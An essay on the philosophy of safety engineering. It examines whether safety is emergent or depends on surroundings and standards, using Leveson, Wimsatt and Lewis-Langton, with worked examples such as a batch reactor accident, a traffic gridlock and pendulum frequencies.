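# Is safety an emergent property, or one that depends on surroundings and standards?

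## The claim that safety is emergent, and the objection to it

In engineering, safety is freedom from losses or risks that the people concerned find unacceptable. Engineers and safety researchers often call it an emergent property, meaning one that a whole has because of how its parts interact, and that simply combining the parts' own properties does not produce. This description is common in work on aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals, and more recently on artificial intelligence.

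Those who call safety emergent often cite the fact that the same machine can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. The objection is that this fact shows that safety depends on things outside the machine, and a property can depend on outside things without being emergent. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects practical questions, such as what a test of a single component can establish and whether a safety assessment still holds after the machine has moved.

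### Loss, hazard, system and environment

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the best-known proponent of the emergence claim, uses a chemical plant to explain the basic vocabulary. For the plant to injure anyone, chemicals must escape, the weather must carry them instead of dispersing them, and someone must be in their path. The injury is the loss, an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid. Leveson also counts property damage, pollution and a failed mission as losses in her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*.

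The escape of the chemicals is the hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable, so a plant can be in a hazardous state and harm nobody if the wind blows the chemicals away from people. Designers concentrate on hazards because they can control whether the plant leaks, but not the wind or where people walk. Leveson gives a similar example for cars, where driving too close to the car ahead is the hazard and the state of the road affects whether a collision follows.

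The plant is the system being assessed. Its components are its valves, pipes, software and operators. Its environment is everything outside the system's boundary that can affect the plant or be harmed by it, such as the wind and the people in the next village. The analyst chooses the boundary. Someone who assesses only a valve has to treat the rest of the plant as the valve's environment, and much of the confusion about emergence starts with this choice of boundary.

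Definitions of safety vary a little. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on the safety frameworks of AI companies, relies on the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which a thing is safe when none of its risks exceeds what is tolerable. Risk here covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, prefers to define safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders identify as unacceptable, and puts little weight on probabilities. Under both definitions, somebody outside the machine has to decide what is tolerable or unacceptable.

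### Why engineers call safety emergent

The usual argument that safety is emergent starts from a single component. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to estimate its reliability, the probability that it will behave as specified over a given time and under given conditions, but cannot determine from any bench test whether the valve is safe. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson calls statements about a valve's safety meaningless without information about where it is installed, because safety depends on the relationship between the valve and the rest of the plant.

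The book illustrates the argument with an accident at a batch chemical reactor. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just let in the catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified, while the water flow was still low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

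No component had failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The software met its specification, and the relief valve worked as intended. But the plant had no constraint on the relation between the catalyst valve and the water valve, and an inspector could not have noticed this by examining either valve alone.

In his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes the same pattern in general form. Engineers verify each component, assemble the components into a design, and verify that the design has every property they required. The system still fails in operation because it lacks a property they never thought to require. His examples include the mid-air collision at Überlingen and the American helicopters shot down over Iraq by American aircraft.

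This is good evidence for emergence, at least in an undemanding sense, because the surroundings are held fixed and the trouble lies in how the parts work together. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, treats a model's benchmark scores and its robustness to disturbed inputs as facts about a component. On this view, good scores are necessary for a responsible design but do not establish that the system around the model is safe.

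Stoop (2016), in *Safety*, notes that people often treat safety as emergent and argues that designers should pay more attention, early on, to hazards intrinsic to the technology, particularly in high-energy systems such as railways and aviation. This dissent is about emphasis and differs from the objection discussed here. Stoop still allows that the properties designers build in may show up as emergent ones in operation.

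### The processor in Belgium and Ethiopia

In *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), Jan Tobias Mühlberg, a computer scientist then at KU Leuven in Belgium, briefly describes security and safety as emergent properties that apply only to a system "used in a specific context and environment". The objection is aimed at this kind of claim. Mühlberg's example is a processor that operates safely at the outdoor temperatures expected in Belgium but not at those in Ethiopia. Similarly, control software may be acceptably secure on a factory's isolated network but insecure on a public one, where an attacker can alter the messages.

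The processor example compares two identical chips, one sent to Belgium and the other to Ethiopia. They have the same transistors in the same arrangement, and only the weather differs. The example therefore doesn't compare a whole with its parts. It also doesn't mention any interaction between components, which is what emergence is supposed to be about, so it is an odd way to show that safety is emergent.

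Mühlberg has a possible reply. Heat gets into a chip. Transistors switch at different speeds and leak more current when they are hot, so in Ethiopia the parts may well interact differently once the machine is running. But on that reading the example is about whether the processor goes on working, which is a matter of reliability, and here Leveson's book is awkward for the emergence claim. Her text classes reliability as a property of components, in contrast to safety. A footnote then concedes that the environment can affect a component's reliability, and one of the two influences it mentions is excessive heat. So by her own account a property can vary with temperature and still belong to the component. (Her 2026 paper drops the qualification: "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not.")

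Mühlberg makes the point better later in the same paper, arguing that safety and security are emergent because they involve the qualities of hardware, software and operating environment and the interactions among them. This is a claim about interaction if the environment counts as one of the interacting parts. The processor example, as it stands, does not support this claim.

Writers often move from calling safety emergent to saying that it depends on surroundings, and Leveson does too. After calling safety emergent, she adds that a component may be perfectly safe "in one system or in one environment" and unsafe in another. Moving a valve to another plant changes both the parts it interacts with and its environment, because the rest of the plant is its environment. Moving a whole plant to another valley changes only its surroundings. The word "context" covers both cases. Habli (2025), in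 *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, does not use the word "emergent" but combines the ideas in a similar way, writing that safety, "as a whole system property, is inherently sensitive to its context". *The Conscience Fallacy* starts from the Guide 51 definition and presents Leveson's emergence claim as its engineering consequence, although the definition concerns which risks people will tolerate and does not mention parts and wholes.

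### The objection in steps

No one seems to have published the whole objection as one argument. Its premises come from systems theory, the philosophy of properties and safety engineering. It also relies on the term "extrinsic". A property is extrinsic when a thing has it partly because of how other things are, so an exact duplicate placed elsewhere may lack it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts.
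2. A system's safety can change while its parts and their interactions stay the same.
3. A property that can change in this way is extrinsic.
4. Being extrinsic does not imply being emergent, and being emergent does not imply being extrinsic.
5. So the fact that safety depends on context is no evidence that safety is emergent.

The first step should be the least controversial, though theorists disagree about how to describe the relation between a whole and its parts. Alex Ryan, in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (2006), rejects the usual talk of higher and lower levels and ties emergence to the difference in scope between descriptions of the whole and of its parts. This still compares a whole with its parts, which is different from comparing one country with another.

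Leveson has a clearer example of the second step than the processor, which is complicated by heat. Firing a gun in a desert with nobody for hundreds of miles is safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun works the same way both times. Similarly, the chemical plant becomes less safe if people build a village downwind of it, even if nothing in the plant changes.

The third step is close to being a definition. The fourth needs two counterexamples: an extrinsic property that isn't emergent, and an emergent property that isn't extrinsic. A pile of ten 3-kilogram bricks weighs about 294 newtons on Earth and about 49 on the Moon, so its weight is extrinsic, but it isn't emergent, because in either place it is just the sum of the weights of the bricks. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the shape of an apple as a standard case of an emergent property, one that has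 no meaning in a description of single cells. An exact duplicate of the apple would have the same shape anywhere, so the shape isn't extrinsic.

Step 5 follows less strictly from step 4 than the layout suggests. Dependence on context could be evidence of emergence without implying it, just as smoke is evidence of fire without implying it. Somebody could argue that, among engineered systems, properties that vary with context also tend to depend on interaction, so finding the one should raise our confidence in the other. The argument is safer if step 5 means that dependence on context is no evidence *by itself*. Someone who knows only that a property changes from place to place cannot tell whether it behaves like the weight of the bricks or like the safety of the batch reactor. To find out, they would have to look at how the parts combine, and any support for the claim of emergence would come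 from that further fact.

### What safety depends on

The argument rests mostly on its second step, which involves more than one kind of dependence. Safety depends on surroundings, as with the gun and the village. It also depends on standards, because people must decide what counts as a loss and how much risk they will tolerate. Habli calls the acceptability of risk a complex social notion rather than a technical one, and Mühlberg likewise ties safety to the levels of risk that society and its regulations accept. If a regulator halves the permitted exposure to a chemical, a plant can become unsafe by the regulator's standard even though neither the plant nor the village has changed.

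Safety also depends on what the system does. A plant may be safe at half load and unsafe at full load, and Leveson notes that a landing procedure can be safe in some circumstances and unsafe in others. Some writers, such as Erik Hollnagel, tie safety even more closely to activity. His "Safety-II" defines safety as a condition in which as many things as possible go right. But activity is the weakest support for step 2, because a plant that does something different usually has parts that interact differently, and the change in its safety may then be evidence for emergence.

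### A modest conclusion and a bold one

The conclusion in step 5 removes only one argument for the emergence of safety and leaves the others intact, including the argument from the batch reactor. The five steps do not show that safety is only relational and not emergent. That stronger conclusion needs an extra premise, that no property can be both extrinsic and emergent. Step 4 does not support this premise, because if neither feature implies the other, a property may have both. A critic who drew the stronger conclusion would also have to explain the reactor accident without appeal to the way the two valves worked together, which looks hard to do.

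The nearest published forerunner of the objection comes from software engineering. Crnkovic and Larsson, in *Classification of quality attributes for predictability in component-based systems* (2004), wanted to know which properties of a software system a developer can predict from its components. They sorted properties into five types:

- directly composable ones, such as the memory a program occupies, which in the simplest case is a sum over the components;
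- those that also depend on the software's architecture;
- those derived from several different properties of the components, where the authors place "emerging" attributes;
- those that depend on how people use the system;
- those that depend on the state of the system's environment.

Their example of the last type is safety. The same system, used in the same way, may be more or less safe in different circumstances, because the possible catastrophe differs. They call confidentiality and integrity emerging attributes but do not use the phrase for safety. This is weak support for the bold conclusion, because when they asked twelve researchers to classify a long list of properties, the researchers' answers matched theirs 67% of the time, and the researchers reported low confidence in about 60% of their answers.

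A year later, *Concerning Predictability in Dependable Component-Based Systems* (Crnkovic, Larsson and Preiss, 2005) allowed the types to overlap. It examined 26 combinations of the five types and found real examples for only eight. Safety is its example of a property that is at once emerging, dependent on use and dependent on the environment. The modest conclusion is consistent with this classification, but the bold one would require removing "emerging" from it.

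## What safety engineers mean by "emergent"

The first step of the objection treats emergence as a relation between a whole and its parts, but does not specify the relation. A critic can make the claim that safety is emergent look extravagant by reading a lot into the word. On the least demanding reading, an emergent property is one that is not aggregative, so nobody can find it by adding up or averaging the same property of the parts. People can derive a weakly emergent property from the parts, but only by working through their interactions. Only a strongly emergent property is irreducibly new, because nobody could derive it even with complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement.

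Philosophers argue mostly about the weak and strong readings. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes the puzzle of features that depend on lower-level physical ones and yet seem partly autonomous from them. Rushby explains weak emergence more practically as behaviour of the whole that people can compute from the parts, but only by simulation. Ladkin (2022), in *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Its patterns can be surprising, but anyone with enough patience can work them out from the rules, so the game cannot be an example of strong emergence.

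### Weight, balance and gridlock

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the least demanding reading an exact form. Most scientists, as Wimsatt argued in *Aggregativity* (1997), call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and this is compatible with explaining the property by means of the parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, lists four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate:

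- **Intersubstitution:** the property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
- **Size scaling:** adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its character.
- **Decomposition and reaggregation:** the property stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and puts it back together.
- **Linearity:** the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

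A property that fails any of these conditions is emergent in Wimsatt's sense. Whether it fails one can depend on how the analyst divides the whole into parts.

Leveson (2020) contrasts the weight of an aircraft, which engineers can calculate by adding up the weights of its components, with gridlock on the roads, which they cannot calculate this way. Wimsatt's four conditions support the contrast. Weight meets all of them, at least while gravity stays the same. Swapping two seats leaves the aircraft's weight unchanged, and adding a 20-kilogram seat adds 20 kilograms. If mechanics take off the wings and weigh everything separately, the total is the same, and no seat makes another one heavier.

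The balance of an aircraft depends on where its cargo is. If a loader moves 500 kilograms of cargo 20 metres towards the tail of a 50,000-kilogram aircraft, the weight stays the same but the centre of gravity moves back by 500 × 20 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 metres. A large enough shift can make the aircraft uncontrollable. Balance fails the intersubstitution condition, so it is emergent by Wimsatt's test, yet the loader can predict it with one multiplication and one division.

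Gridlock fails more thoroughly. Suppose a single-lane, one-way road runs round a city block, with room for ten cars on each of its four sides. Drivers can turn a corner only when there is a space on the next side. With 39 cars, there is one gap, and the traffic creeps forward. If a fortieth car fills the gap and the drivers at the corners all want to continue round the block, everyone stops. Adding one car has changed the character of the traffic, so size scaling fails.

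Now suppose that one driver on each side wants to leave the loop at the next corner. If these four are at the front of their queues, they leave and the others can move, but if they are at the back, nobody can move. Intersubstitution fails because changing the order of the same cars, with the same destinations, changes whether traffic moves. Reaggregation fails because an engineer who studied each side separately, with an empty road beyond the corner, would find four streets flowing freely and miss the jam that appears when they form a loop. Linearity fails because each stationary car holds up the one behind it. Still, anyone who knows where the cars are and where they are going can work out the jam by hand.

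Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate separately, but they do when connected in the right way to a voltage source. If the resistance is small, the frequency is about 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance. Wimsatt considers this a clear case of emergence, so he rejects any definition that requires an emergent property to resist explanation.

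The batch reactor from the previous section behaves like the city block, because the catalyst and the low flow of water were each harmless without the other. Linearity rules out this kind of interaction. But some safety figures do add up. A company with ten identical plants, too far apart to affect one another, should expect ten times as many accidents as a company with one. So an analyst will find that safety is emergent when dividing a plant into valves, but may find something close to a sum when dividing the company into plants.

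The drawback of Wimsatt's test is that it counts so many properties as emergent. In his table of examples, only mass is truly aggregative. Even volume is not, because salt and water take up less room once the salt dissolves. Reliability is not aggregative either, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use emergence to distinguish safety from reliability. A system's reliability depends on how its parts are arranged as well as on how reliable each part is. If two pumps each have an independent 90% chance of working, a system that needs both has an 81% chance of working, and a system that needs only one has a 99% chance.

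### When separate analyses cannot be combined

Leveson draws the line in a slightly different place. She insists that engineers can always decompose a system they have built, since they built it by putting components together. An analyst can divide an airport into its shops and its air-transport facilities, or into the airlines that operate there. What analysts cannot always do is combine separate analyses of the components into an analysis of the whole, and she calls a property emergent when this fails. Combining the analyses works only if separating the components does not distort whatever the analyst is studying. For that, four assumptions must hold:

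- each component operates independently;
- each component behaves in the same way when someone examines it alone as it does within the whole;
- the components are not subject to feedback loops or nonlinear interactions;
- analysts can examine the interactions two at a time.

Real traffic violates the third assumption because drivers who sat in a jam yesterday may set off earlier today. Rushby gives an abstract case that violates the fourth. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver a property Q. When they connect all three, C's behavior, such as a particular kind of failure, disturbs the interaction between A and B, and the system loses P even though A and B are behaving correctly. Rushby says this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

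The reliability of the two-pump system is emergent by Wimsatt's test but not by Leveson's. An engineer can calculate it from the reliability of each pump and the way the system uses them, and Leveson accepts that engineers can analyse the reliability of simpler systems by decomposition. The calculation is wrong if the failure of one pump overloads the other, because the pumps are then no longer independent. So for Leveson, a property can depend on arrangement without being emergent. It is emergent if the facts that engineers gather about components one at a time are no longer true, or no longer sufficient, once the components work together.

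This brings her view close to weak emergence, though she does not require that simulation be the only way to find the answer. According to an appendix to the same paper, every system can display emergent behaviour and most do, and engineers can usually predict it because they know the design. That claim is hard to reconcile with the view that emergence is irreducible novelty.

### The single valve

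Leveson's best-known argument for emergence is that nobody can judge the safety of a plant by examining one valve. It has at least two versions, and their differences affect whether she is arguing from interaction or from context.

Leveson (2004) states that safety arises from the interaction of a system's components. She gives the example of a valve in a plant, where safety depends on the relationship between the valve and the plant's other components, "that is, in the context of the whole". She concludes that a component that is safe in one system may be unsafe in another. "Context" here means the rest of the plant, so her argument is based on how components interact.

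Seven years later, in *Engineering a Safer World*, she keeps most of the wording but adds the example of a gun fired in a desert and in a shopping mall. She also extends the last sentence to cover a change of environment as well as a change of system. The gun example makes safety depend on surroundings, but she uses it to show that safety differs from reliability, not that safety is emergent. She treats emergence as the reason a component can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another.

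The complaint that people infer emergence from dependence on context fits her book less well than it might seem. She instead makes the mistake of inferring dependence on context from emergence. Emergence doesn't imply that a property varies with the environment, as her own example of the apple's shape shows.

The valve argument also has a weakness unrelated to surroundings. Weight is her example of a property that is *not* emergent, yet nobody can find the weight of an aircraft by weighing one seat. To show that safety is emergent, she needs the stronger claim that examining every component separately would still not be enough. The batch reactor, which she describes a few pages before the valve in the 2004 paper, is the better argument because it supports that claim.

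### Whether emergent outcomes have causes

Erik Hollnagel, who originated "Safety-II", sometimes writes as if emergence were something stronger. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, which explains the basis of his method for analysing how activities succeed or go wrong, says that people constantly make small adjustments in their work. Variations in several activities can combine unexpectedly, and the effect may be out of all proportion to any of them. Failures and normal performance are then both "emergent rather than resultant", because nobody can explain them only by pointing to particular parts that worked or failed. Hollnagel's slides, *Understanding how things happen* (2017), add that people cannot understand systems by breaking them into parts.

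Leveson could accept most of this, but not the remark about decomposition. She objects to Hollnagel's 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, which she quotes at length. In it, he says that emergent outcomes cannot be explained by linear causality, in which one event leads to the next, and that a causal explanation is inappropriate and "perhaps even impossible". He calls the causes of such outcomes "elusive rather than real" and describes them as patterns that existed for a time and left no permanent trace.

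Leveson replies that emergent properties do result from the interactions of components, and that engineers can usually explain them. For example, she can explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour. She says that the only accidents she has found in forty years that known processes could not explain were a very small number that nobody investigated properly and some early ones, such as steam-engine explosions, that happened before people understood the physics. She agrees that linear causality cannot explain emergent outcomes but denies that it is the only kind of causality.

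Part of this dispute is about the word "resultant". The contrast between emergents and resultants goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher George Henry Lewes. In a passage quoted in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, he describes resultants as clearly traceable in their components, because they come from adding things of one kind. An emergent comes from the cooperation of unlike things and "cannot be reduced to their sum or their difference". Gridlock is not a resultant in this sense, so Hollnagel uses the word correctly. Leveson uses it in the everyday sense of resulting from something, which gridlock certainly does. Both believe Lewes supports them. The passage supports Leveson's definition, since it is mainly about things that are not the sum of their components, but it also gives Hollnagel some support, because Lewes implies that emergents are harder to trace.

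The rest of the dispute is substantive, and Leveson has the better case. An outcome that no chain of component failures explains may still have causes, as the batch reactor accident did. Hollnagel is inconsistent, because elsewhere in the book he allows that people can explain emergent outcomes, though with "a different kind of explanation", which is almost exactly Leveson's view.

They may also be closer on decomposition than she suggests. The white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* claims only that nobody can decompose systems such as air traffic management "in a meaningful way". A sympathetic reader could take this to mean that analysts can separate the parts but cannot combine the results for each part.

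The remaining disagreement is practical, and *safe by design* (2020), a blog post about the two camps, describes it well. Leveson wants designers to control hazards in advance, and thinks it is dangerous to depend on operators to adapt. Many in Hollnagel's school, resilience engineering, think that every design is incomplete and that operators will always have to fill the gaps. The two camps disagree about how many interactions designers can foresee. The resilience engineers can be right without any strong emergence, because designers can overlook an interaction that they could have derived from the drawings.

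### "Irreducible" properties and new vocabulary

Leveson does invite the strong reading in one way, by calling emergent properties "irreducible" in both the 2004 paper and the 2011 book. Daniel Little (2016), in *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, first attributes a strong conception of emergence to her, but then says that her "irreducible" seems to differ from the usual sense in the philosophy of science, because she thinks the lower levels of a system explain the higher ones. He ends by comparing her view to that of Dave Elder-Vass, who holds that emergent properties are ones that the components lack but that depend on how the components interact and fit together.

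Little's qualification is right. The irreducibility Leveson describes in *Engineering a Safer World* is a matter of vocabulary. She says that the cells of an apple eventually explain its shape, and denies only that the shape can be described in the language of cells.

Rushby says something similar about safety requirements. He cites Black and Koopman's observation that a self-driving car may have "no collision" as its main safety goal, although "collision" means nothing for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator. Engineers who verify each component in its own terms may therefore never write down the requirement that matters most. This practical difficulty is probably the best reason for engineers to talk about novelty.

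But a property can need a new word and still be easy to derive. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a lorry that has stopped 40 metres ahead. The computer takes half a second to react, during which the car covers 10 metres. If the brakes then slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 20² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry. If they slow it by 7, it stops after about 39 metres in total and misses. The specifications of the computer and the brakes need only give a delay and a deceleration. Once someone has defined a collision, school physics is enough to work out whether one will happen.

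Rushby suspects that emergence in this field is "more glitter than substance". He traces emergent misbehaviour to engineers' ignorance of the requirements, the components or the interactions. In his view, a quality stops being emergent and becomes resultant when people learn to explain it. For example, traffic jams look emergent until a model includes the rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. More sophisticated models predict "phantom" jams, which travel along a road as waves.

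By this standard, the rush-hour jam in Seattle is no longer emergent, because Leveson can explain it, but it still is by Wimsatt's conditions. Wimsatt's usage seems more helpful to engineers, because a better model shouldn't change whether a plant's safety depends on how its valves work together.

### Which authors the objection reaches

A critic who takes "emergent" to mean irreducibly novel has a good case against some of these writers. *Principle 9. Emergence*, from a set of ten principles of systems thinking for safety, says that emergent behaviour "cannot be reduced to the behaviour of components". If this means the components together with all their interactions, nothing in the accidents and examples above supports it, though it may mean only the components taken one at a time. Hollnagel is open to the same criticism where he suggests that causal explanation may be impossible. The criticism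 does not apply to Leveson, who thinks engineers can explain emergent properties and usually predict them, or to Rushby, who regards emergence as a sign of ignorance.

However, the five-step objection does not need the strong reading, and it works better against Leveson without it. Wimsatt's conditions all concern what happens when someone changes, rearranges or separates the parts, or how the parts affect one another, and none concerns moving the whole system somewhere else. Sending a processor from Belgium to Ethiopia, or taking a gun from a desert to a mall, therefore does not test for emergence even in the least demanding sense.

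Some writers would object here because their definitions of emergence include the environment. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach* describes emergent behaviour as arising from interactions among a system's constituents *and* its environment, and Leveson wrote in 2004 of components that interact "within a given environment". Wimsatt notes that some accounts base emergence on a property's sensitivity to conditions outside the system, although his own bases it on how the parts inside are arranged. A critic cannot simply assert the first step against someone who includes the environment, and has to argue that the narrower definition is better.

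## Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

The third and fourth steps of the objection depend on the word "extrinsic". A property is intrinsic if a thing has it because of how the thing itself is, and extrinsic otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives a person's mass as an example of an intrinsic property and their weight as an example of an extrinsic one. Sider's *Intrinsic Properties* (1996) classes having long hair as intrinsic and having a long-haired brother as extrinsic.

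The encyclopedia takes its explanation from the philosopher David Lewis, who described the distinction in three ways in a 1983 paper. First, a statement that ascribes an intrinsic property to a thing is entirely about that thing. Second, a thing has its intrinsic properties because of how it is, and not because of how anything else is. Third, any perfect duplicate of a thing has the same intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in their extrinsic ones. These descriptions sometimes give different results. Being Barack Obama, for example, is intrinsic by the second description, because Obama has that property because of how he himself is, but not by the third, because a perfect duplicate of him would be somebody else. Such cases have little to do with safety, and the third description is the most useful here because it can be used to test whether a property is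 intrinsic.

### The duplicate test

To find out whether a property is intrinsic:

1. Decide where the thing ends, and so what belongs to it.
2. Imagine a perfect copy, with the same parts in the same state and in the same relations to one another.
3. Put the copy in different surroundings.
4. Check whether the copy and the original still agree about the property. If any possible surroundings could make them differ, the property is extrinsic. If none could, it is intrinsic.

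If two duplicates differ in a property, that is enough to show the property is extrinsic, but finding two that don't differ shows very little. A copy of the Belgian processor would probably work just as well in the Netherlands. The test also covers imaginary duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being a popular man who weighs 500 kilograms. If no such man exists, no two actual duplicates differ in this property, yet it is extrinsic because popularity depends on other people. Many chemical plants are also one of a kind, so an engineer who applies the test has to imagine a duplicate.

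Whether safety counts as intrinsic depends on the boundary chosen in step 1. The safety of Leveson's valve is extrinsic, because a copy of the valve could go into a different plant. But a copy of the whole plant includes both the catalyst valve and the water valve, so it also copies the relation between them. A relation between parts can therefore be extrinsic to each part but intrinsic to the whole. For this reason the encyclopedia advises against using "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic". Having longer legs than arms depends on how a person's limbs are related, but a perfect duplicate of the person would have this property too.

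The batch reactor's design flaw was intrinsic in this way. An exact copy of the plant in any country would have frozen its controls in the same dangerous position if it had received the same low-oil signal at the same stage of the process.

New surroundings can alter the copy, which complicates the test for the safety examples. The encyclopedia discusses a stretched rubber band, whose shape depends on the forces pulling on it. Most people would still call the shape intrinsic, since a perfect copy would also be stretched at that moment. So surroundings can cause a thing to have a property without making the property extrinsic.

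The processor example runs into this difficulty. When the chip arrives in Ethiopia, it is a perfect duplicate of the one in Belgium, but after an hour in the heat its transistors are hotter and it no longer is. If it then makes errors, the two chips are behaving differently while in different internal states, and the duplicate test doesn't apply. The test does show that the chip's fitness for the local climate is extrinsic, because the two chips differed in that respect before anyone switched them on. The examples of the gun and the village avoid this difficulty.

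### A plant alone in the universe

Defining "intrinsic" in terms of duplicates also requires defining "duplicate". If duplicates are things that share all their intrinsic properties, the definition is circular. Marshall, in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness*, finds this circularity in Lewis's 1983 account. Lewis defined duplicates as things that share all their "perfectly natural" properties, but his explanation of that phrase seems to require that the properties be intrinsic. Engineers can mostly ignore this problem because they can list what to copy (materials, dimensions, positions, temperatures and so on) without using the word "intrinsic".

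Lewis and Langton (1999), in *Defining ‘intrinsic’*, look for a better definition. They start from a proposal by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, that a property is intrinsic if it could belong to a "lonely" thing, one that exists without any other object that might not have existed. Lewis had objected that loneliness itself could belong to a lonely thing and yet is not intrinsic. The repair is to require that four cases all be possible:

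- a lonely thing has the property;
- a lonely thing lacks it;
- an accompanied thing has it;
- an accompanied thing lacks it.

Loneliness now fails the test, because an accompanied thing cannot be lonely. Being a cube passes, as it should, but so does being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube, which is plainly extrinsic. Lewis and Langton therefore exclude "disjunctive" properties, which are either-or combinations of more natural ones, and their negations. They call the remaining properties "basic intrinsic properties". Two things are duplicates if they have the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in it. This keeps the duplicate test but defines "duplicate" without starting from "intrinsic".

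The four cases show fairly clearly that safety is extrinsic. Suppose that everyone a chemical plant might harm, and everyone who would mind if it blew up, is outside its boundary. If the plant were alone in the universe, it could leak without causing anyone a loss. One of the four cases, a lonely plant that is unsafe, is therefore impossible.

If the operators are inside the boundary, all four cases are possible, because a lonely plant could poison its own staff. But safety still doesn't qualify as intrinsic. A plant is unsafe if it endangers people inside or outside it, so safety looks like the negation of an either-or property, and Lewis and Langton don't count such negations as basic intrinsic properties. Two duplicate plants can also differ in safety if only one has a village downwind.

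### Mere Cambridge change

When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of what the philosopher Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge change", in which a thing acquires a new description through a change elsewhere. His death was a change in him but not, in itself, in her. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers more or less agree that an event really changes a thing only if the thing gains or loses an intrinsic property.

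Corrosion in a pipe is a real change in a chemical plant, and an inspector who examined only the plant would find it. Building a village downwind is a mere Cambridge change in the plant, and the same inspector would miss it, but it can make the plant just as unsafe. The word "mere" is therefore misleading if it suggests that such changes are unimportant.

Cambridge changes help the critic because they have nothing to do with parts and wholes. We don't explain how a woman became an aunt by describing how her organs interact. Similarly, when a plant becomes unsafe because a village is built nearby, the plant's valves don't explain the change.

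However, the valves may still help explain why the plant is unsafe now. Building the same village downwind of a warehouse full of bricks would endanger hardly anyone. The village makes the chemical plant unsafe only because the plant can release poison, which may depend on how its valves work together. So a change in safety can be a mere Cambridge change even though the plant's safety, before and after, depends partly on interactions inside it.

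### Four kinds of property

Step 4 of the objection is that neither being extrinsic nor being emergent implies the other. One way to check this is to classify properties both as intrinsic or extrinsic and as aggregative or not. Here "emergent" has its least demanding sense, "not aggregative".

Mass is intrinsic and aggregative. Ten 3-kilogram bricks have a total mass of 30 kilograms, and a perfect copy of the pile would have the same mass on the Moon.

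Weight is also aggregative, but it is extrinsic because it depends on local gravity. A 50,000-kilogram aircraft weighs about 489,000 newtons at the equator and about 491,600 at the North Pole, where gravity is slightly stronger. The difference is about the weight of 265 kilograms of luggage. Yet the weight of an aircraft is Leveson's standard example of a property that is *not* emergent. If dependence on surroundings were enough to make a property emergent, weight would be emergent too.

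A property can be intrinsic without being aggregative. An example is the frequency at which two 1-kilogram blocks vibrate on a frictionless surface when they are connected by two light springs, each with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. If someone pulls the blocks apart and lets go, they vibrate at a frequency of (1/2π)√(2k/m), where m is the mass of each block and k is the combined stiffness of the springs. With the springs side by side, k is 400 newtons per metre and the blocks vibrate about 4.5 times a second. With the springs end to end, k is 100 and the frequency falls to about 2.25. The frequency is not aggregative, because it changes when the same parts are rearranged. But it is intrinsic, because the masses and stiffnesses don't depend on location, and a copy on the Moon would vibrate at the same rate.

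The shape of an apple, the objection's earlier example, could serve the same purpose. However, the encyclopedia notes that some philosophers deny that shape is intrinsic, because an object's shape may depend on the curvature of the space it occupies.

A pendulum's frequency is an example of the remaining combination. For small swings, it is (1/2π)√(g/L), where g is the strength of gravity and L is the length of the string. With a 1-metre string, the pendulum swings about 0.50 times a second on Earth and 0.20 times on the Moon, so its frequency is extrinsic. It is also not aggregative, because tying on another metre of string reduces the frequency to about 0.35 swings a second on Earth instead of doubling it.

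| | Aggregative | Not aggregative |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | Mass of a pile of bricks: 30 kg anywhere | Frequency of the blocks and springs: 4.5 or 2.25 per second, depending on arrangement |
| **Extrinsic** | Weight of an aircraft: 489,000 N at the equator, 491,600 N at the North Pole | Frequency of a 1-metre pendulum: 0.50 per second on Earth, 0.20 on the Moon |

Since every combination has an example, the two distinctions are logically independent.

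Leveson's sense of "emergent" is more demanding. An engineer can calculate both frequencies from separate measurements of the parts, so the right-hand column needs different examples for her sense. The jammed city block from the previous section is one example. A perfect copy of the block, with its forty cars and their drivers, would be jammed anywhere, so the jam is intrinsic to the block. Now suppose the jam is holding up an ambulance on a side road. This also results from how the cars obstruct one another, but it is extrinsic, because an identical jam with no ambulance waiting would not hold one up.

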